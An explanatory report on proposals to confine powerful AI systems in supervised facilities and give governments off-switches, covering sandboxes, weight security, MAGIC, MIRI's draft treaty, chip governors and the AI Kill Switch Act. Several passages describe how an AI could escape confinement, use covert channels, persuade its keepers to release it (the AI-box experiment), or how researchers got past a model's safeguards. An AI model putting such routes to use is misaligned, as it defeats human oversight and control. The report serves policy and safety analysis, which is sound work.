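# Confining powerful AI systems in supervised facilities with off-switches: the proposals and their limits

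## What it means to confine an AI system, and where the idea came from

Confining an AI system, which many writers also call "containment" or "boxing", means using physical, network and software barriers to limit what the system can reach, affect or copy itself to. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and lawmakers have proposed requiring confinement for the most powerful systems. Under these proposals, companies would train and run those systems only in supervised facilities (data centres or laboratories under outside inspection or authority), and somebody would always hold a working off-switch. An off-switch is anything that stops an AI system, from a command that ends a program to a breaker that cuts a building's power.

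People want to confine AI systems for different reasons. Some fear loss of control, in which human oversight no longer constrains an autonomous AI system. They worry most about misaligned systems, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. Others worry mainly about theft, since a rival company or a foreign state could copy a model that cost a great deal to make. Still others worry about misuse of a capable model for fraud, cyberattacks or making weapons. A barrier that helps with one of these problems may do little for another because of what a model physically is.

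### What there is to confine

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for doing arithmetic with them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers arrive at the weights. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which some developers own and others rent. In post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and rewards for good answers. The field calls computing power "compute" and measures a training run in FLOPs, each of which is a single arithmetic operation such as one multiplication.

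The chips are in data centres. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of these sites from satellite images and permits, counts neighbouring buildings that run AI hardware under a common owner or operator as one AI data centre. In late November 2026 it covered 99 of them, with the largest concentration in the United States. The biggest was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, where the computing hardware could draw 1,246 megawatts. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the average draw of the city of San Diego at about 800 megawatts. A site of this size can serve several models and companies, because operators can run many jobs side by side or divide the halls among customers. The owner may not be the user. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the older Colossus 1 and Anthropic, a competing AI developer, as its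 user.

All this machinery produces a file containing the model's weights. In a study of how to protect weights from theft, the American policy research organisation RAND (2024) put the size of leading models in the terabytes, which a few ordinary hard disks can hold. The study also shows that training a model costs far more than running it. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly cost $78 million and took thousands of GPU-years, meaning that a single chip would have needed thousands of years. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Somebody who obtains the weights therefore avoids nearly all the expense. They still need some chips and the model's architecture (the plan for the arithmetic), which RAND regards as harder to keep secret than the weights. Some developers publish their weights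 for anyone to download, and nobody can recall these "open weights" afterwards.

Running the finished model is called inference. When a service starts up, its operators' software copies the weights from ordinary computer memory into the memory of the AI chips. The weights stay there for as long as the service runs, according to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on guarding weights against theft. The chips read the weights for every piece of output but never change them, so the copies are interchangeable. A company with many customers runs thousands of identical copies at once, often in several data centres. In October 2026 a report in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* series estimated that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once on the most capable models, known as frontier models. An agent is an AI model set up to pursue a task over many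 steps with tools such as a command line or a web browser.

All of this can happen before a public release. Developers also use new models internally, and Bengio and colleagues point out that outsiders know especially little about those models.

### Three things that "containment" can mean

The word covers three different undertakings, which come from different professions and put their barriers in different places.

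By confining an AI system, security staff mostly mean keeping its weights from leaving. They protect the storage and the chips against thieves, spies and disloyal employees. The size of the file helps somewhat, because terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice than a short document. Even so, RAND's 2024 study counted one or possibly two permanent leaks of models that were then among the strongest anywhere, and cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

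AI safety researchers more often use "confinement" to mean keeping a running system's actions inside a boundary. The usual tool is a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that carries out the model's actions so that they cannot affect anything outside. A stricter measure is an air gap, which means that the computer has no network connection to the outside world. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) points out that an air gap does not protect the system's tests, monitoring equipment or underlying hardware from tampering. An air gap is also impractical for a commercial product, because customers expect to reach the model online.

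Lawmakers and campaigners tend to use confinement in another sense, to mean keeping the development of powerful systems inside licensed facilities. This restriction is a legal one, and it applies to an industry. Licensing gives inspectors the right to enter a facility and check that the locks and sandboxes exist, and it makes doing the same work anywhere else an offence, but it does not by itself stop data from leaving the building.

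An ordinary job shows how far the three can be separated. Suppose a bank hires a coding agent from an AI company to repair a fault in its payment software. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design that separates "the brain from the hands". The weights sit on chips in a data centre, a program called a harness sends them requests, and the code the model writes runs elsewhere, in a sandbox. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* adds that a log of every request, action and result connects the brain and the hands. The sandbox therefore encloses what the model does, not the model itself.

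If someone at the bank sets a network rule wrongly, the agent could reach the live payment system while looking for a missing test file and alter real accounts. Its actions would then have crossed the boundary, even though no weights had moved and the data centre's licence was still valid. Alternatively, the sandbox could hold while an employee of the AI company copies the weights to a disk and sells them. The agent would go on repairing the bank's software, and nothing unusual would appear in the log. Or the weights and the sandbox could both stay secure while the company rents a hall full of chips in a country without inspectors and trains its next model there. The technical safeguards in that hall might be excellent, but nobody outside the company could know.

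A company can still stop an agent that acts outside its sandbox, because the agent runs on chips the company controls, but it cannot stop a model whose stolen weights run on somebody else's chips. The barriers are not fully independent, because an agent with access to the wrong part of a network might reach the stored weights. People usually picture this case when they speak of an AI "escaping".

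### Off-switches, from one process to a country's chips

Refineries and chemical plants have long had emergency shutdown systems, which halt a process when conditions become dangerous. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies the idea to AI. It distinguishes the levels at which somebody could intervene, from the hardware up to the software and the networks, and notes that each level has its own "owner", who has the technical means to act and may not be the company that built the model.

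At the smallest scale, an operator ends one process, such as the bank's coding agent, and every other copy of the model keeps running. To stop the whole model, its developer must shut down all the copies on machines it controls and refuse new requests. An operator can shut down a building by cutting its network connection or its electricity, which also stops every other model and customer inside. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) treats cutting the power as a last resort. To stop a country's chips, its government would have to halt AI computing at every site on its territory, either by ordering operators to stop or through the hardware itself. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed in September 2026 for Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, suggests a hardware method called a "keep-alive signal", a message from the authorities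 that each data-centre chip would need every minute to keep working.

Anything on that last scale needs preparation. This report uses "shutdown infrastructure" to mean the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict or halt AI activity across many sites or countries. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley that campaigns for an international halt to the development of the most powerful AI, calls this an "Off Switch".

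Switching off a model does not delete it, because its file stays on disk, and whoever has the file can start the model again. Several parties may also control the switches for one model. At Colossus 1, Anthropic can end its own processes, while SpaceXAI owns the building and its breakers.

### From computer security to public policy

The word "confinement" entered computing with *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), a three-page paper by Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Lampson considered a customer who runs somebody else's program, which he called a service, on confidential data. System designers already knew how to stop the service from reading files it wasn't authorised to access, but they didn't know how to stop it from passing the customer's data to the service's owner, and such a leak would usually leave no trace. The confinement problem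 is how to constrain a program so that it can pass information only to its caller.

Lampson's list of possible leaks begins with simple ones, such as a file that the service writes and the owner later collects, and ends with some that are hard to see. If the owner receives a copy of the bill for the service, the amount can carry a coded message. The service can also vary how hard it works the computer, and another program on the same machine can detect the changes in speed and read them as a signal. Lampson coined the name "covert channels" for routes like this last one, which nobody built for communication.

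Total isolation, which forbids a confined program from calling any other program, would close all of these channels. Lampson dismissed it as "quite impractical", because even a routine request to read a file passes through the operating system. He instead proposed letting a confined program call other programs if they are also confined or the customer trusts them. The customer decides in advance what will appear on the bill and what load the program may place on the machine. The operating system must then enforce these limits, if necessary by slowing the program down. Where enforcement takes too many resources, the customer can accept some leakage and limit its rate. Lampson thought a trustworthy operating system was possible, but doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

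Much of this carries over to AI, especially the tradeoff between isolation and usefulness and the need for a trusted component to do the confining. But Lampson was guarding against a person who had written a dishonest program and was waiting outside for the data. An AI system may itself look for gaps in its confinement, and the people who read its output may be one of those gaps.

That version became a topic of its own in the 2000s, when a small group of writers on the future of AI began to discuss "boxing" a machine more intelligent than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried out the idea in a role-play called the AI-box experiment, in which one person played the AI and used text messages to try to persuade another to let it out. Several authors concluded that boxing must eventually fail, and *On Controllability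 of AI* (2020) collects their arguments.

Babcock and colleagues agreed that containment was no long-term solution, but they wanted researchers to use it to test an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine about as able as a person at most mental tasks) while working on more lasting remedies, such as building systems that do not resist correction. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, also treats containment as a way to support testing. It defines the task as stopping the system from tampering with its surroundings without permission and making sure that what the testers observe is genuine. The paper also acknowledges that the available measures seemed too burdensome for competing AGI projects, and raises the question of whether lighter ones would be enough. A more recent line of research, AI control, takes up the practical side of this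 by studying how to get useful work from AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. Confinement is one of its tools.

The laboratory picture assumed one research team, one machine and a system not yet released to the public. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, companies deliberately connected their best models to the internet. By the end of 2025, Bengio and colleagues report, at least 700 million people were using leading systems every week. A laboratory could no longer decide alone whether and how to hold such systems back. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called in an open letter for a pause of at least six months in training anything more powerful than GPT-4, and more than 30,000 people signed it. That November the governments at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, named "issues of control" among the risks of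 the most advanced models.

Off-switches followed a similar course somewhat later. In the summer of 2026, members of both parties in the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. According to Hall, it would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. Feldgoise and colleagues report that some current proposals go further and would let government officials order a shutdown.

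## The case for keeping advanced AI in supervised facilities

Most of the plans for supervised facilities are older than the kill-switch bills in Congress and go further. Under these plans, governments would decide where anyone may build a very powerful AI system and who monitors the work. The plans range from one guarded laboratory to a treaty covering nearly every AI chip in the world.

### From an island to an institution

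Ian Hogarth's *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023) gave the idea its best-known image. Hogarth, a technology investor who had backed more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic, published the essay in the *Financial Times* that April, a few weeks after signing the open letter that called for a pause. He used "God-like AI" to mean a machine far more intelligent than people that would go on learning by itself and could remake the world around it.

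Hogarth borrowed his approach from biology, where governments regulate by degree of danger. They let companies develop drugs as long as the drugs pass clinical trials, but they apply much stricter rules to "gain-of-function" research on viruses and have sometimes halted it. Hogarth would regulate narrow, useful AI like drug development and God-like AI like gain-of-function research. In a thought experiment he called "The Island", everyone trying to build God-like AI would work inside a single air-gapped facility with the best possible security. Any attempt elsewhere would be illegal. A system could leave the Island for commercial use only once it was provably safe.

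Hogarth's precedent was CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which governments have run together without a profit motive for almost 70 years. CERN shows that many states can pay for one laboratory and that good scientists will work there. The comparison is imperfect, though, because no law stops anyone from building another collider. CERN leads its field because the machines cost so much, and it publishes what it finds. Several companies could already afford to train leading AI models in 2023, so only a ban would bring their work to the Island. Hogarth suggested that governments start by controlling access to the newest chips. He did not explain how anyone would prove a system safe.

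Six months later, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed an institution based on a similar idea in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. They thought that plans relying on auditors to examine a finished system would act too late, because a system might gain dangerous abilities during training. Somebody therefore had to watch the training from the start and be able to abort it. They concluded that this required one centralised body to develop advanced AI, with its member states forbidding everyone else to do so.

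They gave the consortium four features. The first, "exclusive", means that only MAGIC could train models above a set amount of computing. Cloud companies rent chips to most AI developers and already track the size of each job, so member states would order them to refuse any larger run. They suggested a limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP). They also described a version with two limits, in which national regulators would oversee training above a lower "Frontier Threshold" and prohibit it by default above a higher "Horizon Threshold". They quoted an estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that perhaps 30 organisations could gather enough chips to train a leading model in 2023, and they expected that number to grow as chips became cheaper. Members would therefore also keep a directory of advanced chips, and would refuse to export chips, designs or manufacturing equipment to countries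 that stayed out or broke the rules.

MAGIC's research would be "safety-focused". Its scientists would start with systems about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs that people can understand and whose limits they know in advance, rather than simply training ever larger models. They would move slowly to more capable systems only after matching existing models with something provably safe. If they could not prove a system safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

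A "secure" facility would have the precautions one would expect at a nuclear weapons site: special hardware with no internet connection, biometric locks, patrols, and researchers who know only their own part of the work. Staff would accept background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and could go to prison for leaking. The site would be in a neutral, stable country such as Singapore.

"Collective" means that any state could join and share in the benefits. The authors expected the first benefits to be scientific, along the lines of AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts protein shapes. Discoveries cost almost nothing to copy, so MAGIC could share them with every member. A state could support the moratorium and receive the benefits without sending its own people into the most sensitive laboratories.

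Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that a single institution might make slower progress on safety than many competing groups. They add that safer designs might perform worse, and admit to lacking substantial evidence that such designs work. If a method for getting the same ability out of a smaller model leaked, others could also use it to make the largest models even stronger. They say little about politics, except to suggest that the United States and a few other countries could begin with national moratoriums and build a treaty on them.

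### A halt instead of a project

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) agree with banning development outside supervised facilities, but they doubt that anyone should be doing the work inside them either. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, May 2025) compares four courses that governments might take. Under "Light-Touch", companies keep making most of the decisions. In a "US National Project", the US government takes charge and races to build superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than human experts at every kind of mental work. Under "Threat of Sabotage", the great powers deter each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that gets too far ahead. Under "Off Switch and Halt", which MIRI prefers, states jointly build the infrastructure for a shutdown and at some point use it to stop frontier development everywhere, possibly for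 decades.

Barnett and Scher rate each course of action on four dangers. One is "lock-in", a harmful political order that nobody can later change, such as a stable worldwide dictatorship.

| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
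| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These are the two authors' own judgments, and most of them follow from one belief. They expect that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would, by default, pursue aims that nobody chose and would probably cause human extinction. A national project would build it with better security but no better understanding of the system. Sabotage might delay it, though only while each side can see the other's projects and reach them quickly enough. Someone who thinks the alignment problem is easier would change most of the first column, and therefore the ranking.

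MIRI asks governments to preserve the option of a halt, because it sees no political will for an immediate one. Barnett and Scher argue that people who disagree about extinction risk could still want the means to stop a dangerous project, for example to prevent terrorism. MIRI's *Summary* of the paper, from April 2026, argues for starting early because the infrastructure could take years to build, and a disaster that persuades everyone it is needed may come too late to help. Barnett and Scher also list drawbacks of the proposal they favour. It would be difficult to put in place, would delay the benefits of AI, and is "not a complete strategy", since a halt does not settle what should happen afterwards.

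### What MIRI's draft treaty would require

In November 2025, members of the same MIRI team published a complete draft treaty with a commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They call the treaty's numbers best guesses and model many of its clauses on arms-control treaties.

The United States and China would lead as the first members of the Executive Council, which would act only by consensus and supervise a staff of experts called the Coalition Technical Body. Other states would join as parties and might later gain a seat on the Council. Scher and colleagues argue that both powers and other countries must take part because the current leads are short. If the United States paused alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two paused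 together but other countries carry on, one of those countries would catch up within roughly two years. The main reward for joining is access to AI chips, which parties could own under supervision and would normally refuse to sell to outsiders. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

The draft covers any set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Chips count as one set if they share a site, if the connections between the machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on a job over a network.

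Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each government must find every such cluster on its territory, register it and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centres can stay where they are, under the same owners, as long as inspectors can get in. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. Governments must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors also follow new chips from the factory to the declared site where they will run. The deadline looks optimistic, since registration of the smallest clusters is expected to run into the second year, according to the proposal's own appendix.

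The limits on training depend on the total amount of computing:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Above 10²² and up to 10²⁴ FLOP | The government reports the run in advance, with all code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing. Developers may use only methods on an approved list. |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
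| Further training of a finished model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The Technical Body may make exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, unless a Council member vetoes them.

The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban begins, so the owner of an unregistered cluster could run small experiments but could not break the ban quickly. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could break it in under three hours, which is why the draft would place the largest sites under supervision first. The ban is deliberately set below the compute used to train leading models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with open weights, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. People could keep using those models, because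 the draft restricts training much more than inference.

This last choice is the one most likely to be outdated by AI progress. In August 2025 the authors judged that existing models did not seem capable enough to advance AI research much on their own. They also wrote that if a model could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI development simply by running, governments would have to supervise inference as well, which is harder and more intrusive. The longer a treaty is delayed, therefore, the stricter it would have to be compared with their draft.

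Limits on computing would also become less effective if researchers kept finding ways to train equally capable AI with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve in three years what takes 27 times as much computing today. The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training of general-purpose AI, training spread over many small sites, and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but see no way to avoid them here.

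Inspectors would monitor the declared sites continuously. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure electricity use and network traffic, and rerun a company's jobs to check that they match what it declared. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off. The American nuclear regulator already keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant. For hidden sites, the draft relies on national intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and "challenge inspections". Members must protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. A government would have 24 hours to open a suspected site to a challenge inspection, and no country would face more than 20 of these a year.

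A challenge inspection needs the Council's consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The other country would then have to rely on its own spies, whatever its inspectors had seen at declared sites, and the enforcement clauses.

Under the draft agreement, a government that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, require the government to give up hardware or call for sanctions. The last resort is "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips, and military strikes on data centres. Any member can take such action on credible evidence that somebody is breaking the rules to build superintelligence, even in a country that never joined. It must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions on which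 it will stop, and the Council reviews the action. Other members promise not to retaliate. A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it can still be attacked after leaving if it starts a forbidden project.

This is hard to reconcile with the low risk of war in MIRI's table. Barnett and Scher criticize Threat of Sabotage because threats can escalate, but the draft treaty also relies on threats. Scher and colleagues reply that similar agreements leave such threats unstated, and that stating them makes deterrence clearer and abuse harder. That answer is reasonable for members that have accepted inspectors and agreed in advance on what counts as a violation, but it is much less reassuring when the threat is against a nuclear-armed state that never signed.

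### Supervising the chip instead of the building

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would build much of the supervision into the hardware. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposes a system much like Nitzberg's keep-alive signal, in which a "governor" licenses AI chips to do a certain amount of computing at a time. The governor would normally be the company that sold the chip, but the system could instead require signatures from several parties, so that no single party had control. Apple already uses comparable hardware features to lock lost or stolen devices remotely.

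An appendix to the essay, which opens with *Compute accounting technical details*, describes how this could happen. The US government would first ask companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. The request would apply to companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use American-made chips. Within about a year, developers would have to register every run above 10²⁵ FLOP, and chipmakers would have to build remote permission into any tightly connected cluster that can perform 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (roughly 1,000 H100s). Next, the United States, China and the other countries able to make advanced chips would negotiate a treaty and set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. The chips would report their use directly to this agency, which could lower the limits as training methods improved, or raise them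 if somebody could guarantee that larger systems were safe.

Aguirre would also bar models from running faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. For systems below the caps, he relies on liability and licensing. He thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, broad generality and the ability to act independently. Their makers would be liable for any harm the systems caused, even if they had not been careless, and executives could face personal penalties for gross negligence. A company could avoid this liability by showing that its system lacked one of the three properties or was reliably controllable. Developers of a system with all three would need approval before training it, and could release it only with safeguards that include a "non-removable killswitch".

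Aguirre's limit on training is a thousand times as high as MIRI's, and his remote permissions start with clusters about 60 times as large. He wants to rule out superintelligence while keeping a large industry that makes controllable tools, and he hopes the threat of lawsuits will discourage companies from building AGI. MIRI wants limits well below the dangerous level, because nobody knows where that level is.

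They also disagree about the hardware. Aguirre believes current chips already have the features needed for a first version. Scher and colleagues think owners could probably get around today's protections, and that better ones are likely to take two to five years to develop. Until then they see no substitute for people on site, so their treaty gathers the chips into buildings. Aguirre accepts that his scheme has weaknesses. As chips get faster, it would cover smaller and smaller clusters and eventually perhaps single processors, and he expects objections about privacy. He would also support *A Narrow Path*, a proposal to send all frontier development through one international body, but he thinks it would take even more political will.

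### The argument they share

For all these differences, the authors reason in much the same way:

1. Companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work, and they may succeed soon.
2. Nobody knows how to ensure that such a system has the aims its developers intended, or how to predict before training what it will be able to do.
3. If its aims are wrong, the harm could be impossible to undo and would not stop at the border of the country that built it.
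4. A developer or country that slows down alone loses ground to the others, so voluntary restraint will not last.
5. Building such a system takes many specialised chips, which few companies can make and which are hard to hide in large numbers.

Governments can and should restrict development of the most powerful AI to places or machines that supervisors can watch and stop.

Hogarth illustrates the difficulty of predicting AI's dangers with the first nuclear test, in 1945. Before the test, some physicists asked whether the bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, and their colleagues could calculate that this was almost impossible. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for a large AI model. This is a good reason for caution, but it does not establish how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues rely heavily on expert opinion about the likelihood. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers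 from leading AI conferences in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. They add that no other industry would accept a risk of that size. The survey records researchers' beliefs, which vary widely, but a government can act on this argument without a precise figure if it finds the low estimates unconvincing.

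The case for applying the plans worldwide depends on the claim that the harm would be irreversible and cross borders. Someone who expects AI accidents to be serious but recoverable could accept the rest of the argument and still support only national licensing. All the later proposals acknowledge that better methods and cheaper hardware weaken the argument about chips every year, which limits how long the plans could work.

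The argument relies on an unstated assumption that supervision makes the work safer. If nobody can tell in advance whether a system is safe, the inspectors can't either. They can count chips, compare a training run with its declaration and cut the power when something looks wrong, but they cannot certify that the finished system will be safe. The proposals deal with this problem in different ways, which is the main reason they differ on what work the facilities should allow.

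### Whether anyone should build it inside

MAGIC would try to solve the problem by having its scientists work at the leading edge from the first day, but on designs that people can understand and limit. MIRI's researchers do not think an official institution would be any better placed to do this than a company. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, "including regulators or an international standards body". They would let companies keep running existing models and making specialised tools, but no one could train anything stronger until alignment researchers had a years-long record of success.

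The two positions disagree about what should happen before anyone knows whether advanced AI can be made safe, but they could converge in the long run. If MAGIC's scientists could never prove a system safe, they would have to stop under their own rules, which would result in the halt MIRI proposes. If alignment research went well, MIRI's treaty could be replaced by a single, internationally monitored project much like MAGIC. Barnett and Scher mention a laboratory modelled on CERN as one possibility.

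Aguirre warns that once people have built a system at great expense, they will be under enormous pressure to use it, and others will be tempted to steal it. MAGIC would feel that pressure strongly, having promised its members cures and economic growth, and its own staff would decide whether the proof of safety was good enough. A halt has a different weakness, because it has to last. Scher and colleagues concede that world leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. If that happened, MAGIC would at least have a team at work, and its members would have something to lose by leaving.

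On balance, the ban on advanced AI outside the facilities has better support than the project inside them. The ban depends only on premises that all these authors share, while the project also requires safer designs that work, for which Hausenloy and colleagues could offer little evidence.

### One site as a single target

One objection to the Island and MAGIC is that they would put everything worth stealing in one place. A spy who got in could copy the most advanced model in the world. The host government or a stronger neighbour could seize the facility by force. Singapore is neutral and stable, but it could not hold off a great power.

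The reply to the concern about theft is that thieves already have many targets and need to succeed at only one. Suppose, for illustration, that ten companies each have an independent one-in-ten chance of losing a leading model in a given year. The chance that at least one of them loses a model is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A single site would need very poor security to do worse, and it could use guards, vetting and isolation that a company serving millions of customers could not. This comparison somewhat favours the single site, because spies who now divide their attention among ten companies would all target it. The single site would still be safer as long as its better defences outweighed the extra attention.

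Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project to support their confidence in secrecy. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and built the first atomic bombs while staying hidden from the public. But it is also evidence against that confidence, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at its Los Alamos laboratory, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union.

The reply is less convincing about the risk of a takeover. Someone who seizes one of ten competing laboratories still has nine rivals, but someone who seizes MAGIC has none. This problem is separate from any wider worry about concentrated power. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, but admit that it would make security and control harder. Aguirre's scheme has no central site to seize, so an attacker would target the governor's signing keys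 instead. If a licence needed signatures from several governments, stealing one key would not be enough.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI want chips kept in a few known places so that other countries can watch them and disable them if necessary. They also suggest that parties worried about withdrawals could keep important AI infrastructure in third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the treaty. Thieves would also have less to take, because the sites would hold existing models, many of which anyone can already download, and chips are much harder to carry off than a file. Bombing such a site would reduce the world's computing power without giving anyone a dangerous system.

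A government could still expel the inspectors and keep the chips. It could then exceed the treaty's training limit within hours, although building superintelligence might take far more computing than the limit allows. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the chips and the factories would be safer, because a country would then need perhaps a decade or more to rebuild them. They chose to keep the chips so that existing AI can do useful work, and they rely on inspection and the threat of force to guard against the added risk.

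## The case for emergency shutdown powers in national law

A government can also require companies that run powerful models to keep a way of shutting them down, and let a senior official order a shutdown. It would not have to move chips into supervised buildings or ban large training runs, and companies could still train and sell what they liked.

In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act would create an emergency shutdown power. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Members of both houses of the British Parliament have proposed a similar power that would extend to whole data centres.

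### Why supporters want the power in advance

Supporters argue that requiring companies to be able to stop a model adds little burden. A company that serves a model from chips it owns or rents can already cut it off, so the law would mostly require it to keep that ability. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), an announcement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, quotes Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group: "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." Beall expects developers who can shut down their agents to release products sooner and win customers in riskier markets. If he is right, most companies would keep the ability without a law, but Brendan Steinhauser of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI says in the same announcement that nothing guarantees this.

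They also argue that people can support an off-switch without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, and the bill's backers do disagree. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI worries about human extinction and calls the bill a step in the right direction. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute emphasises cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Moran thinks AI is going to keep advancing, "and it should". Lieu's office also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. Those voters may not support letting one cabinet secretary decide when to use it, which is a separate dispute.

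The best evidence that governments cannot improvise an emergency shutdown power comes from June 2026. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which could then identify software vulnerabilities and demonstrate how to exploit them. The US Commerce Department responded with export controls on Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

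Lieu's office complains that the department had to use an export law "awkwardly". The episode supports that complaint, since an order aimed at foreigners also cut off every American customer. But it shows that the US government could already get a model taken offline if the company cooperated. A new law would therefore mainly give officials a more precise power, with a procedure for using and challenging it.

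### Earlier promises and duties

Companies and governments had tried weaker versions of the idea. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. Many later published safety frameworks, but nobody could enforce the promise.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires that people overseeing a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants, be able to halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. This gives the switch to the staff using the system, not to a public official. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until December 2027 at the latest for most of these uses.

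California came closest to requiring an off-switch for the largest models. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers, before training a model that cost more than $100 million, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of its training and of every copy under their control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people used them. SB 53, the successor he signed a year later, requires safety frameworks and incident reports but not an off-switch.

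### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act covers

Lieu and Moran also use a figure of $100 million. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), now before the U.S. Congress, covers an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than that at American cloud prices. A company has duties under the bill if it meets all of these conditions:

- It operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one.
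- It offers the system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The conditions apply to operators, although Lieu's office describes these companies as developers. A cloud company that sells access to someone else's model could have to comply, while a laboratory that trained a dangerous model but sold nothing would not. The bill also exempts anyone who provides a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

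The Secretary of Homeland Security would administer the law through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks. Within 90 days of enactment, and every year after, the Secretary would update the definitions of covered companies and systems. Each time, the Secretary would have to consider the cost to small businesses, the need to cover capabilities that matter to national security, and how companies make their weights available.

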